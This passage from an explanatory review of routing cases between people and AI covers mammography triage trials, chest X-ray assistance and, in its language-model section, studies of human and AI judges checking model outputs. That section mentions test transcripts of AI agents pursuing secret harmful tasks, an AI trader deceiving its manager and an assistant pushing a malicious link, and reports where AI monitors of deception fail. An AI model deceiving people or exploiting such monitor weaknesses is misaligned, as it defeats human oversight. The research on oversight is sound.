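A Spanish trial called AITIC went further. Mammograms that the AI classed as low risk counted as normal without anyone reading them, and two radiologists with AI support read the others. According to *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), 31,301 women took part between March 2022 and January 2024. This is full routing, although only the AI's score decided whether the AI or the radiologists handled each case.

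The trial was *paired*: every woman's images also went through standard double reading, so differences between groups of women can't explain the result. Pairing also gives more precise estimates from fewer people. AITIC's confidence interval for the gain in detection, 6.6% to 24.4%, is narrower than PRAIM's, although PRAIM had almost fifteen times as many women. Because radiologists still read the low-risk images in the standard arm, the researchers could see which cancers the AI would have missed.

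Radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower with the AI, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8%, and the trial failed to show non-inferiority on that outcome. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives the recall rates as 4.8% and 5.5% but wrongly reports that they met the non-inferiority test. For every 10,000 women, the AI approach found about 10 more cancers and led to about 70 more recalls. This is close to the rate for standard reading, which needed roughly 76 recalls to find 10 cancers.

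The changes also depended on the type of image. With ordinary digital mammography, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which builds up a three-dimensional picture of the breast, both stayed about the same. The workload fell by more than 60% with either type.

More recalls can use up some of the time that AI saves. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that raising the recall rate in Norway from 3.2% to 5.5% would add 4.6 working years of radiologists' time, more than the programme would save by replacing one of its two readers with AI. The recall rate in AITIC rose by less than a third as much.

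A paired trial is less suited to measuring interval cancers. Doctors presumably must act on a suspicious finding from either reading, so a woman's later health reflects both methods and can't be attributed to just one. MASAI can compare interval cancers between the two methods because each woman had only one kind of reading.

### Where the gains came from

Radiologists can't find a cancer in a mammogram they don't read, so the additional cancers in AITIC must have come from the mammograms they did read, where they had the AI's help and perhaps more time or attention. PRAIM's figures support this. Detection was 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything and 16.7% higher in the version with the "normal" mammograms unread, so the triage itself slightly lowered detection. The alerts made a large contribution. Radiologists in the AI group accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses,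 about 12% of all the cancers in that group.

Triage reduces the number of readings and often the number of recalls. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, pools studies of triage and finds detection practically unchanged, at 1.02 times the standard rate, and recalls down 11%. But the studies had set their cut-offs to preserve the programme's existing sensitivity, so unchanged detection is partly a result of the design. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* makes a similar point about workload. Whoever sets the cut-off chooses how much reading to save, so a 44% reduction in one trial and 64% in another doesn't mean the second AI was better.

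Screening programs can also save readings without any routing. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the AI replaced one of the two readers on every mammogram and people arbitrated. Among 45,602 women, sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with human readers only, and specificity was 96.8% with the AI and 96.5% without it. A trial that compares AI triage only with standard double reading can't show whether deciding case by case has any benefit over this simpler arrangement.

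### Why triage is only partial evidence for routing by competence

The screening studies differ in how far they compared the machine with the person on each case:

| Study | What the AI's score decided | What the rule used about human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leibig and colleagues | AI or radiologist (simulated) | Radiologists' average results, when choosing the cut-offs |
| CoDoC | AI or clinicians (simulated) | Clinicians' results at each score |
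| PRAIM | Tags and alerts | No case-by-case estimate |
| MASAI | One reader or two | None |
| AITIC | No reader or two | None |

The three prospective studies succeeded without estimating human error for each case, because the estimate is hardly needed at the lowest scores, where the machine would be more accurate than any radiologist. So few women with these scores have cancer that "normal" is almost always the right answer, and any radiologist who reads thousands of their images will recall some healthy women.

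This no longer holds further up the scale. Some radiologists may be better than the AI on dense breasts or tiny calcium deposits and others worse, so the best allocation would depend on who is available. None of the prospective studies tested this. They sent the difficult mammograms to human readers without predicting who would read each one best, or whether the AI might do better. The trials are good evidence that a machine can take over easy cases with few additional missed cancers, but little evidence that a router can predict individual human errors, which comparative routing would have to do to justify its extra complexity.

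The software also misses many of the cancers that people miss. In a retrospective study of Norwegian mammograms, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that version 1.7 of an AI model gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of the interval cancers. A newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening and 44.5% of the interval cancers. Some interval cancers were probably not yet visible on the mammograms, so no way of dividing the images between people and the software would have found them.

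### Assigning the case or assisting the reader

In most of these studies, radiologists saw the AI's opinion on the cases they read. An experiment with chest X-rays suggests that this can be a mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, paid most of their 227 professional radiologists to assess past patients from a pool of 324. The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray and sometimes also got the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history or both. The main analysis covered two broad kinds of abnormality, in the lungs and around the heart.

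The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates towards the AI's, but didn't make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. They therefore had useful information to add, but failed to combine it with the AI's predictions.

The average combines opposite effects. Assistance helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure. It also helped radiologists who were uncertain but harmed those who were confident that nothing was there, because they had been right often enough for the loss to show up in the average. Agarwal and colleagues trace this pattern to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated it as independent evidence although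 both came largely from the same image. The second error is the same double counting described earlier for formulas that combine answers.

If radiologists reasoned perfectly, extra information would never make their decisions worse on average, so the only choice would be between the AI alone, which saves time, and the radiologist with AI. Because real radiologists make these errors, it also becomes worthwhile to give the case to the radiologist and hide the AI's prediction.

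Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out the best policy. At each level of the AI's prediction, they estimated the expected errors of the AI alone, the radiologist alone and the radiologist assisted by AI, put a price on those errors and added the cost of the radiologist's time. The policy picks the cheapest of the three. This is the comparative rule with fees from earlier, and like CoDoC it predicts human accuracy from the machine's output. Under this policy, most patients went to the AI alone or the radiologist alone, and few went to an assisted radiologist. If the radiologists had combined the information correctly, the policy would have sent many more patients to assisted radiologists.

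These results come from an experiment and a calculation, and no hospital ran the policy on its patients. The averaged opinions of five chest specialists served as the correct answers, because many of these conditions have no definitive test.

The finding seems to conflict with the screening studies, where radiologists with AI found more cancers. One possible explanation is that the AI's advice was presented differently. Agarwal and colleagues showed readers a probability for every X-ray, including those on which the AI's prediction was uncertain and its advice did harm. Vara's software shows nothing when its prediction is uncertain, and its alerts appear only after the radiologist has given an opinion. Eisemann and colleagues argue that this order limits automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine. No trial described here compared the two ways of presenting the advice, and mammograms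 also differ from chest X-rays in many ways.

A routing policy can also decide what to show the reader. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) describe a policy that chooses whether to consult a person, what to show that person about the AI's prediction, and how to combine the two answers. The policy learns from past records how people respond to each kind of display, and it can adjust its choices without retraining when the price of human time changes. In three tests, one of which used recorded interactions between radiologists and AI, it matched or outperformed the policies they compared it with.

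## Has routing worked in checking the output of language models?

Companies that build language models have to check what the models produce: whether a sentence is true, whether a robot should carry out an instruction, whether an assistant is deceiving its user. Either a person or another language model can give the verdict. Rishub Jain led or co-led three linked studies that collected both verdicts on the same cases and tested whether a router could pick the right one.

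A router in this position knows more than one that must choose before asking the human. It can see how sure the raters were, whether they agreed with each other and whether they disagreed with the model. If everyone gave the same verdict, its choice makes no difference. But people have already done the work by then, so the router can't save them any time, and its only possible benefit is accuracy. (Some of the routers in these studies used only the model's confidence, and those could also run before anyone asks a person.)

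### Fact-checking sentences

The gain from 87.7% to 89.3% described earlier came from using the majority vote of human raters whenever an AI rater's confidence was 62% or lower. Jain and colleagues built the AI rater, which splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations and judges the sentence. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict, with confidence measured as the share of usable runs that gave that verdict. The human raters were 475 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific, and each sentence got about 5.5 ratings.

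| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 62% | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| 62% or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The first row follows from the other two. When the AI goes from confident to unconfident, its accuracy drops by about 32 points, while the humans' accuracy on the same sentences drops by only 11. The AI's low confidence therefore marks sentences that are much harder for the AI but only somewhat harder for people, which is what routing requires.

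Even so, the AI was wrong on about 125 of the sentences it was confident about and about 111 of the others, so more than half of its errors never reached a human.

Jain and colleagues had no separate set of sentences for choosing the cut-off, but two results suggest that the gain wasn't due to luck. A range of cut-offs below 74% also beat the AI alone, and the original cut-off of 62% gave 90.3% when people from the same pool rated the sentences again after more practice. That second test used the same sentences and AI verdicts, though, so it doesn't show that 62% would work for new sentences.

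### A gain of four answers

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tried routing on a wider range of tasks than fact-checking, which people can do with a search engine. Its 1,886 cases came from nine sources and included questions about long stories, graduate-level science, puzzles, facts to look up, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. The AI, a smaller OpenAI model called GPT-5-mini, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. A total of 420 paid raters took part, and their majority vote on a question was the human answer.

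Xu and colleagues left out one source of 300 factual questions because the AI was right on 98.3% of that source's test questions. They used 40% of the remaining cases to calibrate the confidence scores and set the routers' cut-offs, and the other 952 for testing. One router used only the AI's confidence. Another used the human answer only when the raters were confident and the AI was not. A third applied a cut-off to the AI's confidence and also checked that the raters were at least as confident as the AI.

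On the test cases, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The best routers reached 69.3%, or four more correct answers than the AI. With one of those routers, three of the four extra correct answers were to questions that people could look up, and the fourth was to a science question. The deception scores didn't change. Xu and colleagues estimate that a study of this size would detect a true gain of 0.4 points only about 5% of the time, so their result is compatible with a small benefit or none.

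Routing could improve on the AI only in the 8.9% of cases that the AI got wrong and the humans got right. The routers captured less than a twentieth of that possible gain. They gave the AI's answer in at least 93% of cases, as might be expected when the AI was 19 points better than the humans on average.

### Why an oracle gains the smaller of two numbers

The opposite of opportunity is *risk*, the share of cases that the AI gets right and the human gets wrong. Using the human's answer instead of the AI's corrects an error when only the human is right and creates one when only the AI is right. A router therefore beats the AI only if it hands the human more cases of the first kind than of the second.

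Shi and colleagues measured both shares on their 3,957 cases from eight datasets. For each case they took the most common answer of three human raters and compared it with answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The results for Sonnet were:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| Humans wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
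| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The oracle router's 78.0% accuracy, calculated earlier as Sonnet's accuracy plus the opportunity, also equals the humans' accuracy plus the risk. Sonnet is the better single source because the risk is larger than the opportunity. The oracle's gain over the better source is always the smaller of these two numbers, which here is the opportunity, at 12.7 points.

In Xu and colleagues' study, the AI led by 19 points, so the risk (cases where only the AI was right) must exceed the opportunity (cases where only the human was right) by the same amount. That puts the risk at about 28%. When only one side was right, it was the AI about three times out of four, so a router would need strong evidence to overrule the AI. For Sonnet, the split was much closer, at 55 to 45.

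Questions that are hard for Sonnet tend to be hard for the humans too, which reduces the opportunity. If their errors had been independent, the humans would have been right on 62.5% of Sonnet's errors, and the opportunity would have been 0.625 × 34.7%, or about 21.7%. The actual figure was 9 points lower.

Sonnet's errors overlap more with Gemini's than with the humans'. On the 3,163 test cases, an oracle choosing between Sonnet and Gemini would score 74.9%, while one choosing between the humans and one of the models would score 78.1% or 79.1%, depending on the model. The humans were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

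Some disagreements look easy to exploit. One dataset asks whether a household robot should carry out a task. In one group of these tasks, humans refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that humans accepted. Sonnet did better on safe tasks, accepting 15 that humans refused, while humans accepted only one that Sonnet refused. In another dataset, an AI trader reports on a purchase it made after receiving insider tips. Sonnet called 31 honest reports deceptive when humans judged them correctly, and humans made the reverse error on only two.

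### 260 attempts

Shi and colleagues tried to capture this opportunity with three routing policies. The first picks the human or the model, whichever is more confident. The second picks the human when the model's confidence is below a cut-off. The third uses the confidence of both to estimate how likely each is to be right, and picks the likelier one. They measured the model's confidence in four ways, including asking the model directly and counting how many of its five answers agreed. They used some of these scores raw and rescaled others. Together with the datasets and several pairings of humans and models, this gave 260 configurations.

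For each configuration, Shi and colleagues kept whichever policy did best on the test cases. This choice favours routing, since some policies will do well by luck. Even so, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. (Half of the configurations used humans who had received help from an AI, which turns out to matter.)

The results look slightly better in a separate count over all the test cases. Picking the more confident side, with confidence measured by agreement between answers, raised accuracy by 0.9 points for both Sonnet and Gemini. Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% alone to 67.9%, compared with 79.1% for the oracle.

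The two results differ partly because they use different baselines. The 0.9 points are a gain over the model alone across all the cases, while the average of −0.3 compares each configuration with the better source on its own dataset. For example, on 1,227 questions about cultures around the world, Gemini was right on 67.0%, the humans on 71.0% and the router on 70.0%. The router was three points better than Gemini but one point worse than the humans. A company that knows which dataset a case comes from could use the humans' answers for all of these questions without a router.

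Routing did work on one dataset. On 240 questions whose answers can be found by searching the web, Sonnet was right 81.2% of the time and humans 80.4%, but the router that picked whichever was more confident scored 4.6 points above Sonnet. Similar questions produced most of Xu and colleagues' small gain, and Jain and colleagues studied only fact-checking. Perhaps routing does best on such questions because the person can bring in new evidence, while the model's repeated answers show that it is guessing. But a large gain isn't guaranteed. Gemini was right on 89.2% of the same 240 questions, and routing added only 0.4 points.

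### Confidence that doesn't separate right from wrong

The signals available to Shi and colleagues' routers were weak. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, and agreement among the human raters reached an AUROC of only 0.64.

A model's confidence can fail to show which of its verdicts on deception are right. Xu and colleagues tested 39 measures of GPT-5-mini's confidence on 306 transcripts of possibly deceptive assistants. The best measure had an AUROC of 0.52, barely above chance, although the model's verdicts were right 76.8% of the time. No level of confidence identified a group of transcripts on which the model was almost always right, whereas in breast screening the AI was almost always right on the large group of images with the lowest scores.

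The labels may be part of the problem. One of the three sources, SHADE-Arena, consists of transcripts in which an AI agent has a secret harmful task alongside its official one. Xu and colleagues counted a transcript as deceptive only if the agent completed the secret task. A transcript in which the agent tried and failed would count as not deceptive, so a judge who noticed the attempt would be marked wrong. If there are many such transcripts, even a judge who always knew how sure to be would get a poor AUROC.

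On a different set of 191 cases from eight datasets, the best measure reached an AUROC of 0.81, but this figure probably overstates how well the measure separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of trivia and exam questions and gets 90% of the trivia and 20% of the exam right. If it gives every trivia question 90% confidence and every exam question 20%, its AUROC over all the questions is about 0.85. But within each kind the AUROC is 0.5, because every question has the same confidence. Shi and colleagues warn about this effect and calculate the AUROC separately for each dataset in some of their analyses.

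Rescaling the scores helps less than it seems to. One measure Xu and colleagues used on the deception transcripts was how often the model's answers agreed. Rescaling cut the average error in this measure's probabilities from about 25 percentage points to about 5, but its AUROC stayed at 0.51, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

When Shi and colleagues rescaled scores on all the datasets together, the average error fell to between 4 and 9 points, but within single datasets it remained between 14 and 18. The combined error was lower because overconfidence on one task cancelled out underconfidence on another. The larger error would apply to a router that handles only one kind of task.

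Better signals may be possible. Shi and colleagues calculated how well they could predict whether an answer from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, was right if they already knew whether its four other answers to the same question were right. The average AUROC within datasets was 0.86, compared with 0.70 for agreement between answers and 0.73 for a confidence estimator trained on the model's answers and reasoning. So whether the model gets a question right depends largely on the question, and the usual signals miss much of that.

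### Confidently wrong answers

A model that makes the same mistake every time looks certain. On the unsafe household tasks, Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer all five times. Even if all three human raters answered correctly, both sides were then in full agreement, and the router broke the tie in favor of the AI. This rule discarded 39 human corrections with Sonnet and 18 with Gemini. Reversing it would have recovered them, but it would also have let unanimous human errors replace correct answers from the model.

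These losses were concentrated in the tasks most relevant to safety. On the household tasks and two datasets about deception, a router based on agreement and two versions of a router that read only the question all missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections. On the other five datasets, all three missed only 3% or 4%. Trying several of these routers would therefore not have recovered most of the missed corrections.

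Even when the model is unsure, the human may be no better. Shi and colleagues looked at questions on which at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. Among the cultural questions that only one side got right, the humans were right on 33 and Sonnet on 17, but on a set of reasoning problems Sonnet led 17 to 11. As with films 2 and 3 earlier, a cut-off on the machine's confidence can't separate the cases where the human does better from those where the machine does.

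Predicting human errors was difficult too. Shi and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a person would answer correctly, and its average AUROC was 0.61. With such weak signals, some trained routers sent all or nearly all cases to one side. When humans were paired with Gemini, the policy that predicted each side's accuracy chose Gemini on all 3,163 test cases and missed all 418 that the humans could have corrected. Another router, trained on Qwen's internal state to recognise which questions suit a human, sent 95.8% of questions to the humans.

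Shi and colleagues also had a language model read each question and route it using written rules based on Xu and colleagues' findings. In that earlier study, people were good at spotting social manipulation, such as an assistant trying to get a researcher's email address, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats, such as suspicious links. Averaged over the eight datasets, this router was 1.1 points less accurate than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The patterns that were clear in the earlier study's tasks did not carry over well to these datasets.

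### Help that makes people repeat the model's mistakes

If routers can't find the cases where people are right, one could try to make people right more often by giving them the AI's help. But help from the same model can make people less likely to be right where the model is wrong, and those are the only cases where routing to a person improves the result.

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In the first, Sonnet listed up to three possible answers in random order, with short reasons and none marked as preferred. In the second, Gemini broke the question into smaller ones, filled in its high-confidence answers and left the rest to the rater. The table compares the human committees with the model that helped them. The last column for the assisted raters follows from their accuracy on the model's errors.

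| Human committee | Right overall | Right when the model is right | Right when the model is wrong | Oracle's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% | 78.0% |
| With Sonnet's suggestions | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% | 72.4% |
| Unassisted, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% | 76.6% |
| With Gemini's smaller questions | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% | 71.4% |

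Gemini's help made the raters two points more accurate overall, but it lowered the best score any router could reach by about five points. The raters improved mainly by agreeing with Gemini where it was right, and a router could already have got those answers by assigning the cases to Gemini.

One of the AI trader's reports shows how this happens. The trader bought shares after repeated insider tips and told its manager that the tips had played a part in the decision. The correct label was "not deceptive", and all three unassisted raters chose it. Sonnet's suggestions included an argument for each side, and all three raters who saw them answered "deceptive", with lower confidence on average than the unassisted raters. The model's confidence was low enough that a router with a confidence cut-off would have sent the case to a human. An unassisted rater would then have corrected the model's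 error, but an assisted rater would not have.

On the dataset that includes the trader, when Sonnet's favourite suggestion was wrong but another was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one. The figure was 16% on a dataset about which of two replies a user preferred.

Shi and colleagues can't be certain that the help caused these changes, because they collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies and have no record of assigning raters at random. The assistants also couldn't search the web, while the comparison models could on two datasets. This may explain why Sonnet's suggestions lowered human accuracy by 26.3 points on the factual questions, but it doesn't explain why corrections fell on tasks that didn't require searching.

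Raters' accuracy depends on the kind of help they get. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help against no help, focusing on the 280 sentences that their router gave to people. When raters saw the AI's verdict, evidence and reasoning, they did better where the AI was right but significantly worse where it was wrong. When they saw only the search results and selected quotations, their individual accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong. In a larger follow-up, routing to raters with this kind of help reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% in the original test.

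Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because people who had taken part before could join the follow-up. Without help, individual raters were right on 75.1% of all the sentences in the first round of the study and 82.7% in the last. In the last round, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

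Xu and colleagues gave raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on the cases where it was least confident. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the gain was 17.4 points where the AI was right and only 5.3 points where it was wrong, which was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, raters still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time.

They also tried splitting questions into smaller ones, which failed completely on the 17 deception transcripts in that test. In one transcript, a gardening tutor secretly tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The model split the task into ten questions about things like weeds and keeping cats away, but none was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

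### How the choice of tasks affects the results

Xu and colleagues looked for tasks on which AI does much better than ordinary people, which leaves little for humans to correct. Shi and colleagues left a lot to correct by looking for tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. The difference between opportunities of 8.9% and 12.7% may therefore be due more to the tasks than to the people or the models.

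The raters in all three studies were paid participants from Prolific, not specialists. Experts might correct many more errors on the graduate-level science questions, where Xu and colleagues' human majority was right only 44.3% of the time. It might also be easier to predict which cases experts will get right, if their strengths follow their training. Stronger models would make fewer errors, but none of the three studies shows whether a router would find the remaining ones more or less easily.

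Routing could also have much less room to improve accuracy in everyday checking. Shi and colleagues rejected a test on finding backdoors in code because the screening model was already right on 95.8% of it. On such a task, even a perfect router could add at most 4.2 percentage points.

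## How do routed people and their workload change the result?

A router estimates how accurate people are from answers they gave before it was switched on. Once running, it determines how many cases they get, which kinds, and often what they are told about them. Any of these can change how well they do. Leitão and colleagues warned in 2022 that people may change their behaviour in response to the assignment system. People's performance also changes for other reasons, sometimes within a single morning.

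### Accuracy over a working day

Mou and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Alshabibi and colleagues in which 197 radiologists read mammograms at workshops. Specificity was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. False alarms therefore rose from about 173 to 283 per 1,000 healthy women.

Suppose a machine clears 78% of healthy women at any hour and finds as many cancers as the radiologists do. The radiologists clear 77.2% on average over the two periods, so a router that uses only their average sends every mammogram to the machine. A router that also uses the time sends the early mammograms to the radiologists and the late ones to the machine, and together they clear 80.4% of healthy women.

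Mou and colleagues' method keeps the classifier the same throughout a session, because a disease's appearance doesn't depend on the time of day, and changes only the defer output. They tried two designs. One has a separate defer output for each position in the session, so a session of 50 images needs 50 outputs. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, and takes as input whether the expert's last checked answer was right. In use, the system can check the expert's answers only on images it deferred, so between deferrals it keeps using the last result.

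On CIFAR-10, they simulated experts whose accuracy followed the recorded curves of three real annotators. The table gives the accuracy of expert and machine together:

| Router | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores time | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| One defer output per position | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent, with feedback | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent, without feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

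Feedback from watching the expert added surprisingly little. Most of the gain came from the router having learned in training how the expert's accuracy usually changes over a session. Feedback helped more when the simulated expert departed from that pattern, but even with a temporary 15-point drop in accuracy, feedback added only about 0.6 points for annotator 454.

Mou and colleagues also replayed 200 real answers from each annotator in their original order. The recurrent router beat the one that ignores time by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, close to the simulated gains, although the last is too small to distinguish from chance. The X-ray evidence is weaker because their simulated radiologist followed a pattern from a study of tired residents, and they amplified the decline so that the methods' results would differ. The human-machine team's AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.84 in one group of patients,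 but the gain would be smaller with a real radiologist who tires less.

In all the simulations, the expert's accuracy depends on how far the session has progressed, so the expert tires just as fast when the router sends 5 images as when it sends 50. A real person might rest between images. Zhang and colleagues (2026), whom Mou and colleagues cite, make accuracy depend on cumulative workload instead. That seems closer to how fatigue works, and each deferral then affects how well the person handles the next one.

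### What people hear about a deferred case

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested whether the message shown with a case affects people's answers. They asked 198 online participants whether each of 80 photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An AI had deferred on all 80, which were chosen so that its own prediction was right on half. Each participant saw 20 with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction and 20 with both.

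| | No prediction shown | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% right | about 56% |
| Note that the AI deferred | 61.9% right | about 59% |

(The right-hand column follows from the averages in the paper.) Bondi and colleagues didn't measure effort, but they suspect the note made people expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder.

The predictions lowered accuracy overall, even though they were right as often as they were wrong. Compared with no message, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points and an incorrect one lowered it by 8.7. When the AI was right, most participants would have agreed with it anyway, so its prediction had few answers to correct.

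These effects are small for the system as a whole. The router deferred only about 1% of photographs, so a gain of 3.5 points on those adds about 0.035 points to the total. The effects would matter more in a hospital that defers a third of its films. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same pattern to hold for other tasks or for people with more expertise.

In a study of clinicians, deferral had a worse effect. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or several of these at once. Each clinician handled three patients alone and then six with an AI that scored all three conditions. For a randomly chosen half of the clinicians, the system hid the scores that were likely to mislead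 and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. These are the results for the conditions on which the AI was mostly wrong:

| | Clinician alone | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left untreated despite needing it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The clinicians left 42% of the conditions that needed treatment untreated, the same share as when they saw the wrong scores. This rise from 31% is statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% is not. Simulating this system from the clinicians' solo answers, as most studies of deferral do, would instead have predicted the figures in the first column.

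Before they started, the clinicians had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some still read it as a "no", or that the scores still shown drew attention away from the condition whose score was hidden. The rate of missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 among those who had, so training might help, although the two groups also differed in age and profession.

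The three patients without AI always came first, so some of the change could be due to order. The system also knew the true diagnoses when it chose which scores to hide, so a real system would show more wrong scores.

The two experiments don't really contradict each other. Bondi and colleagues compared people who knew about a deferral with people who didn't, using photographs with only one question to answer. In the clinical study, the AI withheld its score for one disease but still showed scores for others. No group had scores hidden without a message, so the study can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of the remaining scores. The policy from Gao and colleagues chooses both whether to ask a person and what to show them. It could in principle learn these effects for each workplace, but only from records that cover the displays it chooses between.

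Deferral may also change how people feel about the work. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2023 study by Hemmer and colleagues found people could feel more capable and more satisfied when handling cases an AI had actually deferred than when handling randomly chosen ones. Pesenti and colleagues take this as a sign that good delegation can improve a team's performance. The clinicians, by contrast, rated patients as slightly harder when the AI deferred than when they worked alone.

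### A different mix of cases

Routers tend to defer rare conditions more often than common ones, because classifiers are trained on few examples of them and identify them with less confidence. Pesenti and colleagues showed this with three standard methods and a set of chest X-rays in which 3.2% of the training films showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10% of all films, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. If the condition is equally rare among the films to be routed, it will appear in 12 to 16 of every 100 films the radiologist receives, compared with about 3 of every 100 films overall.

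When the mix of films changes, even a perfectly rational reader should read some of them differently. Suppose a faint line is ten times as likely on a film with a collapsed lung as on one without. If 3% of the films in a pile show a collapsed lung, a film with the line has a 24% chance of showing one. If 14% do, the chance is 62%, and the best answer changes from "no" to "yes". A radiologist who still assumes the old mix will answer "no" on such films and be wrong about most of them, and a record of her accuracy on the old pile won't reveal this.

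Real readers also miss a larger share of targets when few of the images in their pile contain one, roughly 10% or fewer. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, an experiment from 2013, tested it in breast screening. The researchers slipped extra cases into the ordinary work of a practice with 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists also read mammograms in a laboratory session where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a larger share of cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because a laboratory session differs from clinical work in other ways, such as having no patient waiting for the result.

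This suggests that a triage system could help radiologists simply by removing healthy women's mammograms, but the resulting rise in the share of cancers may be too small to have that effect. If nobody had read the 57% of mammograms that the AI tagged as normal in the German PRAIM study, the share of cancers among the rest would have risen from about 0.6% to about 1.4%. The 2013 researchers thought the increase from 0.3% to 1% in their own study was unlikely to affect readers, so a higher share of cancers probably doesn't explain the extra cancers found in the screening trials.

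The prevalence effect is a bigger problem for anyone who measures human accuracy on a specially assembled set. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) studied how high prevalence affects radiologists, using a set with one woman with cancer for every healthy woman. That makes cancer about 80 times as common as in German screening. A router trained on answers from such a set could overestimate how accurate the same radiologists are in the clinic.

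Pesenti and colleagues had 226 people each sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Some participants got a balanced set and others got a set dominated by one kind. Those with a lopsided set did worse on the common kind, whichever it was, whereas the prevalence effect would lead them to miss the rare one. The favoured explanation is that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves when the same answer kept coming up, but this rests on exploratory analyses. A radiologist who has read deferred cases for months would presumably know the mix, so the effect might fade with experience.

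Routing can also leave people with less experience. A radiologist who rarely sees routine films gets little practice with them, and a trainee may never get the easy cases that others learned on. If the network then breaks down, the hospital has to give the network's share of the films to people who are out of practice. A router that relies on their old records would overestimate their competence. The experiments on deferral messages couldn't have detected this loss of skill, because each participant took part for about half an hour or less.

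### When one person is best at everything

The routing rule also has a practical flaw because it doesn't limit anyone's workload. If one fraud analyst is more accurate than her colleagues and the machine on every purchase, the rule sends her every purchase. A penalty for using her time would reduce her share, but Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) object in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that a fixed penalty can't adjust to shifts and days off. They instead limit the number of cases each person gets and choose the assignments for a whole batch together.

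Here are three purchases, with the probability that each decision-maker gets them right. Ana and Ben have time for one purchase each.

| Purchase | Machine | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 95% |
| 2 | 60% | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | 70% | 90% | 65% |

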